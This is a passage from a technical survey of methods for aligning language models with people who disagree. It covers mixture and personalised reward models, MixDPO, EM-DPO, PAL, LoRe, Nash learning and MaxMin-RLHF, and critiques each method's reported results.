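Li and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback, which ranks four responses to each prompt separately by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The methods had to sort the rankings by criterion without being told which criterion each ranking used. MiCRo and two other methods based on pairs got about 27% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. MoPLEx, which uses whole rankings, got 71%. It also lengthens each ranking by generating extra responses, which nobody judged, and assuming that they would come last. The groups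 in this test were criteria, not people with different tastes.

A third approach looks for the main directions in which chosen and rejected responses differ. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) represents each option as a list of numbers, subtracts the rejected option from the chosen one, and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. Each direction and its opposite serve as simple reward functions. The method extends an earlier one for language models, and the paper tests it on simulated control tasks such as driving. However, the differences would vary from pair to pair even if everyone had the same preferences, so the analysis can find directions that people don't disagree about.

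### MixDPO and the mixed logit

Economists use the mixed logit to model choices such as how people travel to work. Each option has attributes, such as price and travel time, and the weight given to each attribute varies across people according to a probability distribution. If that distribution is a bell curve centred near zero, some people like an attribute that others dislike.

MixDPO, by Imai and colleagues, applies a narrower version to language models. Its only attribute is an overall score, and people differ in choice sharpness, written $\kappa$, which is how reliably they pick the response they value more. As before, let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of writing A instead of B. The predicted vote share is an average over the population:

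$$P(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{\kappa \sim p(\kappa)}\big[\sigma(\kappa h)\big]$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded votes. Ordinary DPO is the special case in which $\kappa$ equals the KL coefficient $\beta$ for everyone. (An unrelated method by Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, is also called MixDPO. It trains on easy pairs before hard ones.)

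Since $\kappa$ is always positive, everyone leans towards the same response, and only the strength of the preference varies. MixDPO could fit a 70% vote for A with a population in which 40% always choose A and the other 60% barely care and choose almost at random. It cannot represent a population in which 70% want a recommendation and 30% want questions. A policy that always writes A suits everyone in the first population but gives 30% of the second the response they like less. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

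On any one pair, averaging over $\kappa$ only replaces the logistic function with another S-shaped curve that flattens more slowly at the ends, which gives votes that strongly contradict the policy a higher probability. Suppose an annotator chooses A when $h = -50$. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives that choice a probability of 0.7%. One of the distributions Imai and colleagues started from gives it 4.9%, and the policy update is less than a third as strong as DPO's.

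They tried two families of distribution for $\kappa$ and learned its parameters together with the policy. For the lognormal version they approximated the average with 16 random draws per update, which increased training time by about 2%. The gamma version has an exact formula, which for positive $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\kappa h)\big] = 1 + \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (-1)^n \left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + nh}\right)^{s}$$

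where $s$ and $\lambda$ are the shape and rate of the gamma distribution. Computing it from a long but finite sum added about 10% to training time.

### Results for MixDPO

Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets. PRISM has over 1,500 annotators and Community Alignment has over 3,000, and both include prompts about contested values. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has about 115 annotators, served as a more uniform comparison. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's answers with the same model's answers before preference training, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers.

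| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

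The lognormal version beat DPO in all six cases, but only its gain with Pythia on PRISM was statistically significant. The gamma version gained 11 to 12 percentage points with Pythia on PRISM and Community Alignment, but lost 11 and 17 points on HH-RLHF. These losses are a problem for the method because, where preferences are uniform, the distribution should narrow to a single value and MixDPO should perform like DPO.

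A second set of results in the same paper shows smaller gains. DPO with Pythia on PRISM won 58.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% in the first set, and the gamma version's lead shrank from 11 points to 5. The lognormal version fell 4 points behind DPO with Pythia on HH-RLHF. Learning the distribution made no consistent difference. With Pythia on PRISM, a lognormal distribution with fixed parameters won 63.5% of the time, and learned ones won 61% to 65%.

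MixDPO also increased the average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses for most groups of PRISM annotators. Imai and colleagues take this as a sign that MixDPO preserves the preferences of smaller groups. But the gap can grow without the policy ranking any more pairs correctly, because the predicted votes depend only on the product $\kappa h$. Halving everyone's $\kappa$ and doubling $h$ fits the votes equally well.

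The same ambiguity affects the learned variance of $\kappa$ as a measure of how much a dataset's annotators differ. The variance was generally highest on Community Alignment and lowest on HH-RLHF, as Imai and colleagues expected. But halving $\kappa$ cuts its variance to a quarter, and in the gamma version the mean of $\kappa$ was also lower on HH-RLHF. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would remove the effect of scale.

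## Learning types and individual profiles when annotators are tracked

If a dataset records which votes came from the same person, developers can check whether that person's tastes are consistent across prompts. They only need a code number for each annotator, not a name. They are still learning how reward functions are distributed across a population, but with linked votes they can also estimate where each person falls in that distribution.

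Few people cast enough votes to train a reward model of their own. Developers can instead learn most of the model from everyone's votes and use each person's votes to set only a few numbers. Depending on the method, those numbers are the person's probabilities of belonging to each type, a position between prototypes, a learned vector, or weights on shared reward functions.

### Sorting annotators into types

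Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people belong to $K$ types, and train one policy for each type. They don't know at the start who belongs to which type or what each type prefers, so their algorithm, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating the two. This is a standard technique called expectation-maximization (EM).

The E-step holds the policies fixed and calculates $\gamma_{ik}$, the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to type $k$:

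$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(v_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(v_{ij})}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the annotator's $j$-th vote, $P_k(v_{ij})$ is the probability that someone of type $k$ would cast it, and $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of the population that belongs to type $k$. The vote probabilities come from the type's policy, as in DPO. The M-step then holds the $\gamma_{ik}$ fixed and updates the shares and the policies, where $n$ is the number of annotators:

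$$\eta_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \gamma_{ik}, \qquad \pi_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log P_\pi(v_{ij})$$

Each type's policy is updated using DPO, with each vote weighted by the probability that the person who cast it belongs to that type. Developers store $K$ type probabilities per person. They can compute these for a new person by applying the E-step formula to that person's votes, without further training.

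Suppose EM-DPO has found two types of annotator, each with its own implicit reward function. The first type makes up 70% of the population and chooses a straight answer over a list of questions 80% of the time. The second type does so 30% of the time. A new annotator votes on three such pairs.

| | Weight on type 1 (straight answers) | Weight on type 2 (questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before voting | 0.70 | 0.30 |
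| Chooses the questions | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chooses the straight answer | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Chooses the questions | 0.34 | 0.66 |

After the first vote, for example, the weights are in the ratio $0.7 \times 0.2$ to $0.3 \times 0.7$, or 0.40 to 0.60. Three votes reverse the ranking of the types but leave much doubt. If the newcomer is of the second type, it takes about seven votes on average to become 95% sure. If the two types instead chose the straight answer 60% and 50% of the time, it would take about 190 votes. A few votes can therefore be enough, but only on pairs where the two types choose very differently.

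Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators from four countries. Each of the 1,500 training annotators answered 32 opinion-poll questions, choosing answers with probabilities taken from real polls in the annotator's country. The table shows how often the trained policies predicted the choices of new simulated annotators.

| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
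| One policy for everyone (ordinary DPO) | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One policy per country, using the true labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO helped in two countries and hurt in the other two, for an average gain of half a percentage point. The comparison slightly favours EM-DPO because the researchers used the test votes to pick the best policy for each country. They did not test how accurately the method assigns an individual to a type.

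Even the true country labels added only one point on average. A person's country is evidently a weak predictor of how they will answer one of these questions, since most countries contain people on both sides. In the earlier study of prompts about gender, people of the same gender or ethnicity also disagreed a lot. These results are a reason to learn types from votes instead of defining them by demographics.

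Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum rather than falling into distinct types, and that EM can reach a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Shirali and colleagues object that EM adds a lot of complexity without guaranteeing the right answer.

An annotator's preferences may also vary by topic. Someone might want short answers about cooking and long ones about the law, but EM-DPO assigns each person a single type across all prompts. MoPLEx, the method by Li and colleagues for fitting groups to whole rankings, uses the same two steps but assigns a type to each ranking instead of each person, so the same annotator can belong to different types on different prompts. However, the annotator's other answers then no longer help to identify the type, so each ranking has to contain enough information by itself.

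This is why MoPLEx lengthens rankings with machine-written responses. Li and colleagues tested the assumption that these responses would rank last by scoring them with reward models trained on each criterion, and about 81% scored below the original responses. Training on longer rankings takes more time and memory, since every type's model has to score every response. MoPLEx scores a few responses exactly and estimates the rest from the slope of the score function, which cut running time and memory by up to a factor of three. Li and colleagues report average improvements of 43.7% in sorting rankings by type and 15.2% in predicting them across UltraFeedback and PERSONA, a dataset of simulated personas.

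### Placing people between prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows for people who fall between types. It builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. The model represents responses as points in a space and assumes that each person has a favourite point and prefers whichever response is closer to it.

PAL learns $K$ prototype points $p_1, \dots, p_K$ from everyone's votes and treats each person's ideal point as a weighted average of them:

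$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad P_i(A \succ B) = h\big(\lVert f(B) - f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(A) - f(a_i)\rVert^2\big)$$

The weights $w_{ik}$ are never negative and add up to 1. The learned function $f$ maps responses that people see as similar to nearby points, and $h$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function.

For the bakery question, suppose the space has a single dimension, directness, with the list of questions at 0, the recommendation at 10, and a response that mixes the two at 5. The two prototypes are at 0 and 10. A person with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on them has an ideal point of 6, so they like the mixture best, then the recommendation, then the questions. In EM-DPO, the same weights would mean that the person belongs entirely to one of the two types, but we aren't sure which.

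Developers store $K$ weights per person. For a new person, they fit only these weights to that person's votes and keep the map and the prototypes fixed. Until the person has voted, they can use the average of everyone's weights.

A second version of PAL makes the prototypes depend on the prompt, so a person can want different things from a recipe and a contract. This only partly accounts for differences between topics, because each person's weights on the prototypes are the same for every prompt. Someone who sides with one prototype on cooking must side with the same one on law.

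Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of the Reddit summary data in which summary length determines preference. Most users prefer longer summaries and a minority prefer shorter ones. With ten votes from each newcomer, PAL predicted 91.6% of newcomers' choices, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data. With 20 votes, the two accuracies were about equal. A personalised form of DPO predicted 91.0% of choices by people in its training data but only 55.3% of newcomers' choices, the same as ordinary DPO.

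The preferences over these real summaries were artificial. Ten votes are very informative when there are two groups that differ on one visible feature, but real tastes are unlikely to be so simple. On real votes between generated images, PAL was about two percentage points more accurate than PickScore, a much larger model trained on the same data. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) argue in *PAL*, an earlier version of the work, that the datasets hide personal differences because annotators who follow a strict rubric have little room to express their own tastes.

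### Inferring a vector from a few votes

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid fitting anything when a newcomer arrives. They train an encoder, a network that reads a person's votes and outputs a bell-curve distribution $q$ over a vector of numbers $z$, which summarises that person's tastes. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. Both networks learn together by minimising

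$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \text{votes})}\big[-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{votes})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for a reward function that depends on $z$. The second pulls each person's distribution towards a standard normal, $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, so that the encoder keeps only details that improve the predictions. The second term's weight, $\lambda$, is separate from the KL coefficient for the policy.

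Developers store one vector per person and get a newcomer's vector by running the encoder on that person's votes. Poddar and colleagues compare this to asking each user two to eight questions from a fixed survey. Since $q$ also shows how uncertain the encoder is, developers can choose the questions whose answers would reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way gave equally good results with half as many questions.

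The language experiments used simulated people who followed GPT-4's ratings of different qualities. With two types, one judging by helpfulness and the other by honesty, variational preference learning predicted 76% of choices with Llama 2, while a single reward model predicted 47%. With four types and the much smaller GPT-2, the figures were 61% and 53%. Part of the 29-point gain with two types arose because the researchers removed the pairs on which all types agreed, leaving only pairs on which the two types disagreed. If the types are equally common, no single reward function can predict more than half of those choices correctly.

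The method can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often learns to output the same distribution whatever the votes, which is called posterior collapse. The reward model can already predict many votes from the text of the responses, and a few noisy votes give little information about a person, so $z$ is of little use early in training. Ignoring $z$ reduces the penalty to zero but leaves a single reward model for everyone.

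Kim and Kim's remedy is to invent an opposite for every annotator, someone who chose the other response in every pair. When training works, the average vectors of an annotator and their opposite turn out to be mirror images, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same spread. When it collapses, the two are identical. Swap-guided preference learning therefore adds a term to the loss that rewards mirror images:

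$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\ell$ is the logarithm of the variance, and $\eta$ is a weight (unrelated to the population shares above). Nobody resembles these opposites, who would prefer wrong answers to right ones. They are useful because an annotator and their opposite have the same texts, so the encoder can only separate them by using their choices. Kim and Kim also replace the bell curve with a more flexible distribution, and give the vector more influence when its signal is clear.

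They tested the method on the same kind of simulated users. The table gives the results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward model | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Distribution of scores for each response | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Variational preference learning | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 63.7% | 62.2% |

With four types, variational preference learning collapsed at every penalty strength tested. The swap-guided version never collapsed, gained about five percentage points and added less than 2% to the training time. With two types, the original encoder did not collapse in this comparison, since 91% of the numbers in its vector varied between people. But it predicted votes no better than the single model, so a vector can vary between people without being useful. The large advantage Poddar and colleagues measured did not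 reappear. One likely reason is that this data included pairs on which the types agreed, since the single model did much better than 50%.

### Weighting shared reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler design, borrowed from systems that recommend films. They learn a small set of reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_B$ from everybody's votes and describe each person by a weight on each function:

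$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\, R_b(x,y)$$

Training fits the functions and the weights together by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on each person's votes. As in PAL, the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Developers store $B$ weights per person. For a new person, they keep the functions fixed and fit only the weights to that person's votes.

Suppose LoRe's two reward functions predict an 80% and a 30% chance of choosing the straight answer, as the two types did. LoRe looks for the blend of the two that best fits the votes. The newcomer chose the questions, the straight answer and the questions again. The best blend therefore predicts a one-in-three chance of the straight answer, with a weight of 0.07 on the first function. EM-DPO gave the first type a weight of 0.34, because it started from the population's shares and three votes moved it only part of the way. LoRe has no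 such starting point, so its weights are unstable when they are based on a handful of votes. One more vote for the straight answer would raise the first function's weight to 0.38.

Bose and colleagues compared the methods on simulated and real people. The table shows how accurately each predicted newcomers' votes.

| Newcomers | Votes from each | Single reward model | Variational preference learning | PAL | LoRe |
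|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated (PersonalLLM) | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Real, comparing Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Real, from PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated test suits LoRe unusually well because each simulated person's preferences came from a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, and LoRe assumes that people's preferences have this weighted-sum form.

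The Reddit test used the actual votes of 40 paid workers, half of whom were treated as newcomers. LoRe beat a single reward model by only 2.4 percentage points, even with 50 votes from each newcomer. The other two personalised methods did slightly worse than the single model when each worker in the training data supplied 150 votes, although they had beaten it with 100.

PRISM is the hardest test of learning from sparse votes, with about four votes from each of 643 people in the training data and 643 newcomers. PAL predicted 70.8% of the votes of people it had trained on but only 59.0% of newcomers' votes, while LoRe predicted 71.0% for both groups. LoRe's ten-point gain over the single model is surprisingly large for so few votes per person. Bose and colleagues found that LoRe's accuracy rises as newcomers supply more votes, so personal votes do help. But some of the gain may come from LoRe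 overfitting less than the single model, since overfitting is easy with only about 2,500 training votes and 4,096 numbers describing each response. Giving every newcomer the same average weights would show how much the personal votes contribute.

Because the shared functions stay fixed, developers can also update people's weights with little new data. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes doing this as a society's values change. A new group of people would answer a small subset of the original questions, and developers would fit only their weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate someone's preferences. The demonstration used simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose views on matters such as authority and equality differed. Freedman allowed negative weights, so that some people could dislike what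 others value. The approach can only follow changes that the original functions can express, so it would miss a new concern that nobody's earlier votes reflected.

### From predicted votes to better answers

These experiments with language models measured how well a method predicts votes, but better predictions don't guarantee better answers. Researchers can test predictions on votes they held back from each person. Bose and colleagues explain that few test the answers because they can't ask the same people about newly generated responses once data collection is over. AI judges are a poor substitute for those people because the judges' training usually assumes one ranking that suits everyone.

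Poddar and colleagues trained personalised policies, but only for simulated tasks such as moving to a user's preferred place in a maze or putting a bowl where the user wants it. These policies did better than those trained on a single reward function. The learned rewards were much larger for some people than for others, so before training the policies, Poddar and colleagues replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that response to the alternatives. This amounts to a Borda count for one person.

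*RE-PO*, which tracked real annotators to estimate their reliability, reports improvements in generated answers. Llama-3-8B improved, and Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. But a single judge scored the answers, so the result doesn't show whether people with different tastes each got answers they preferred.

Personal rewards also create a risk of echo chambers. Someone who has decided to open a bakery may vote for encouragement every time. A policy trained on that person's reward function would keep encouraging them, and they might never see the questions that three in ten annotators thought a prospective owner should answer first. The same could happen with political opinions. Accuracy on held-out votes cannot reveal this problem, because a reward model that had learned to favour flattery would predict those votes correctly.

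One defence is to personalise only some qualities. Developers could let each person's votes set the length and tone of the answers they get, and use a shared standard for accuracy and for whether an answer mentions serious risks. This is easier if developers collect separate votes on each quality. LoRe's functions come without labels, so developers would have to work out what each one rewards before deciding which ones users may adjust.

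### Profiles and privacy

A code number hides an annotator's name but links all of their votes, and a long record of opinions may be enough to identify someone. The profile can also be sensitive, because if one shared function rewards religious answers to moral questions, a high weight on it suggests the person is religious. Since a profile is only a few numbers, a developer could keep it on the user's device, but the training data would still contain other people's linked votes.

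Kalra and colleagues remove the links from the training data. Their method finds the main directions in which chosen and rejected options differ, using anonymous votes, and only a new user's votes have to be linked. If $\Delta_j$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected options in the newcomer's $j$-th vote, and the newcomer casts $m$ votes, the weight on direction $d_k$ is

$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \log \sigma(d_k \cdot \Delta_j)\big)}{\sum_l \exp\big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \log \sigma(d_l \cdot \Delta_j)\big)}$$

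This resembles the E-step with equal starting shares, except that it averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them. For the newcomer with three votes, it gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62. After 300 votes in the same proportions, the weights would be the same, whereas the E-step would put nearly all the weight on one type. Averaging keeps a few votes from having too much influence, but it also keeps a long record from making the profile more certain.

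Kalra and colleagues report that the method predicted new users' preferences better than variational preference learning in simulated tasks such as driving and reaching for objects, and took far fewer resources to train. The method also accepts any number of votes, whereas they say the encoder in variational preference learning needs a fixed number. That encoder collapsed in their longer tasks, as Kim and Kim had found with language.

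### Whose votes to collect

Developers with a limited budget also have to decide whom to ask. One way to save money is to have a language model predict each person's votes from a description of them, then collect real votes for only some of the pairs. But the predictions will be worse for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a method for spending the budget where it helps most.

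They give each person a score $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for how accurately the training labels represent that person's preferences. It equals 1 minus the average squared error of the labels, and a real vote counts as having no error. The value of asking person $i$ about pair $j$ is approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the estimated error of the predicted label, $M$ is the number of pairs per person, and $w_i$ is a priority that the developers assign. A tutoring service, for instance, might give extra priority to students who like to work things out for themselves. The last factor favours people whom the labels represent badly, and does so more strongly as $\rho$ falls below 1. With the researchers' settings of $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, correcting the same error is worth about four times as much for someone with a score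 of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9. The algorithm repeatedly picks the most valuable question and updates that person's score. Ding and colleagues prove that this maximises their estimate of the total benefit.

To estimate the error before asking anyone, they compare the predicted probability $\hat p$ with the average prediction $\mu$ of three other language models:

$$s_{ij} = \mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\mu)\hat p^2 = (\mu - \hat p)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

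The first part of the expanded formula is large where the models' predictions differ from the original prediction, and the second is large where their predictions are close to 50%. The score is 0.25 both when every model predicts 50% and when the original prediction is 50% but the other models predict 0% or 100%. The method may therefore use votes on pairs that a person is indifferent about, then record an arbitrary choice as a firm preference.

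Ding and colleagues collected votes for 20% of the pairs and used predictions for the rest. When they prioritised a chosen group and people who were poorly represented, DPO policies trained on this mixture recovered 75% to 86% of the accuracy lost by using predictions alone. The policies also better predicted the preferences of people absent from the training data, using only written descriptions of them. However, the "human" votes in these training runs came from datasets of simulated characters. Simulated characters may be easier for a language model to predict from descriptions than real people are, so developers could need to collect a larger share of votes from real people.

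## Choosing one policy for people who disagree

Even if developers know how reward functions are distributed across a population, they still have to decide what a shared model should write. They need a rule for turning that distribution into a distribution over the policy's outputs, and reasonable rules can give completely different results.

### One population, four rules

Suppose three groups of people ask the bakery question. Response A recommends opening the bakery, B lists questions to answer first, and C is now a sample budget. The table shows how much each group values each response, out of 10.

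| | Share of people | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Group 2 | 35% | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Group 3 | 25% | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In each pair, everyone votes for the response they value more. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%, so the majorities form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, four rules give four different policies.

| Rule | Result for A, B and C | Policy |
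|---|---|---|
| Highest Borda count | 52.5%, 55%, 42.5% | Always B |
| Highest average utility | 6.5, 5.6, 5.45 | Always A |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | 3, 0, 4 | Always C |
| Nash learning | No score for single responses | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

RLHF and DPO follow the first rule, because their scores rank responses by Borda count. Borda count and Nash learning need only the vote shares, but the other two rules need the utilities, which cannot be inferred from anonymous votes.

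### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward model and works with vote shares directly. Halpern and colleagues, in their survey, describe it as a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person votes for one of them. Writing $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the chance that $\pi$ wins, Nash learning looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

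$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The game is symmetric, so some policy can always get at least half of the votes against any opponent. In the bakery example, that policy has to be a mixture, because always writing A loses to C, always writing C loses to B, and always writing B loses to A.

In a three-way cycle, the right probability for each response is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If B beats C by 50 percentage points, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 30, the policy should produce A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. B gets the smallest share even though it is the Borda winner. Against an opponent that always produces C, the policy wins with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and it also ties with opponents that always produce A or always produce B.

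Social choice theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery. When there are only a few possible responses, linear programming can find it exactly. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so developers approximate it through self-play, training the policy against earlier versions of itself. A KL penalty on both players keeps them near the reference policy.

If one response beats every other in head-to-head votes, unpenalised Nash learning produces a policy that always gives that response, even if each majority is only 51%. Disagreement alone is therefore not enough to make the policy mix responses.

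### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, base their rule on the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. If $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The algorithm needs linked votes because it uses expectation-maximization to sort annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected score and updates the policy to raise that score. *MPO* (2025) relates this objective to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as low as possible. In the bakery example, all the weight falls on group 3.

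Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews written by GPT-2. In the simulated data, 80% of people preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. The compromise was easy because a review can be both short and positive, and neither group cared much about the other's criterion.

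They then trained Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, for three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
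| One reward model, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

With groups at 10 to 1, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices poorly. For the first pair, it predicted only 42% of them correctly, against 72% of the majority's. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from equally sized groups, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and there it gained 0.8 to 8 points. All six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, but the test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

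### Can votes show who is worst off?

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons cannot identify the worst-off group. Suppose we add 6 to all of group 3's utilities, making them 9, 6 and 10. Its votes stay the same, but it is no longer true that group 3 is worst off whichever response is written. The max-min policy switches from always writing C to writing B 64% of the time, A 19% and C 17%, which gives every group a utility of 7.25. The ranking by average utility stays the same because every average rises by 1.5.

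This is why only a weighted sum of people's scores (an affine rule) gives a ranking that such shifts cannot change, as their theorem described earlier shows. The theorem excludes both max-min and the product of people's utilities, known as Nash welfare (distinct from Nash learning). Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights because counting some people more than others would need a strong justification.

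The objection is a practical problem for MaxMin-RLHF, because its algorithm compares the scores of separately trained reward models. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so the group with the lowest score may not be the worst off. Developers could instead compare each group's gain over the reference policy, since the zero point cancels out of the gain. But if the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, no change would benefit all three groups, and the max-min rule would leave the policy unchanged.

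The theorem concerns what comparisons can support, and it does not show that the average is fair. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. An average can also justify a serious loss for a small group if enough other people gain slightly. Developers who accept these objections need evidence about how well off people are, such as ratings on a scale that means the same thing to everyone.

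A drawback of max-min is that it ignores how large the groups are and how much the other groups lose. Switching from A to C raises group 3's utility by 1 and lowers group 1's by 5. Max-min would require the same switch even if group 3 were one person in a million.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

If developers aim for average utility, they can ask how far short a method that uses only votes might fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(x)-u(y))\big)$, where the choice sharpness $\kappa$ is the same for everyone. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility it delivers, given unlimited votes. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the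 achievable utility.

They prove that if each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa/4}{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12} = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is close to $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large. For $\kappa = 5$ it is 2.53.

This number comes from an example in which a prompt has a great many responses. A minority values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. A minority member votes for the special response 99.3% of the time, 49.3 points above half. A majority member votes against it 51.2% of the time, 1.25 points above half. If the minority is 2.47% of the population, these effects cancel and the overall vote between any two responses is tied.

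Minority members feel 100 times as strongly as majority members, but their votes are only 39.5 times as lopsided. The special response therefore has an average utility $100/39.5 = 2.53$ times as high as any other. Since every vote is tied, no method can identify the special response, and a guess will almost always be wrong.

Nash learning achieves this bound exactly. For $\kappa = 5$, Gölz and colleagues' key inequality says that the vote share of $x$ against $y$ exceeds one half by at most

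$$1.25 \times \text{average utility}(x) - 0.493 \times \text{average utility}(y)$$

The Nash policy gets at least half of the votes against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. If $x$ is the Nash policy and $y$ is this best policy, the expression therefore cannot be negative, so the best policy's average utility is at most $1.25/0.493 = 2.53$ times the Nash policy's. The argument still works when both policies have to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, because the Nash policy then gets at least half of the votes against every permitted policy, including the best one.

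RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. Without a KL constraint, their distortion is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and at most the square of the Nash bound. For $\kappa = 5$, the formulas give a distortion between 3.5 and 6.4.

A KL constraint can make the distortion much worse. Suppose almost all comparisons involve a popular response C that the reference policy almost never writes. The policy can't move far enough to write C often, so it has to choose between A and B. But the reward model's scores for A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. A small minority that loves B can make B do slightly better against C, even though A has a much higher average utility. The policy trained with RLHF then writes B. In one version of Gölz and colleagues' example, A's average utility is about 3 times B's for $\kappa = 5$ and about 220 times B's for $\kappa = 10$. The ratio grows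 exponentially with $\kappa$. If developers sample the two responses in a pair in a correlated way instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

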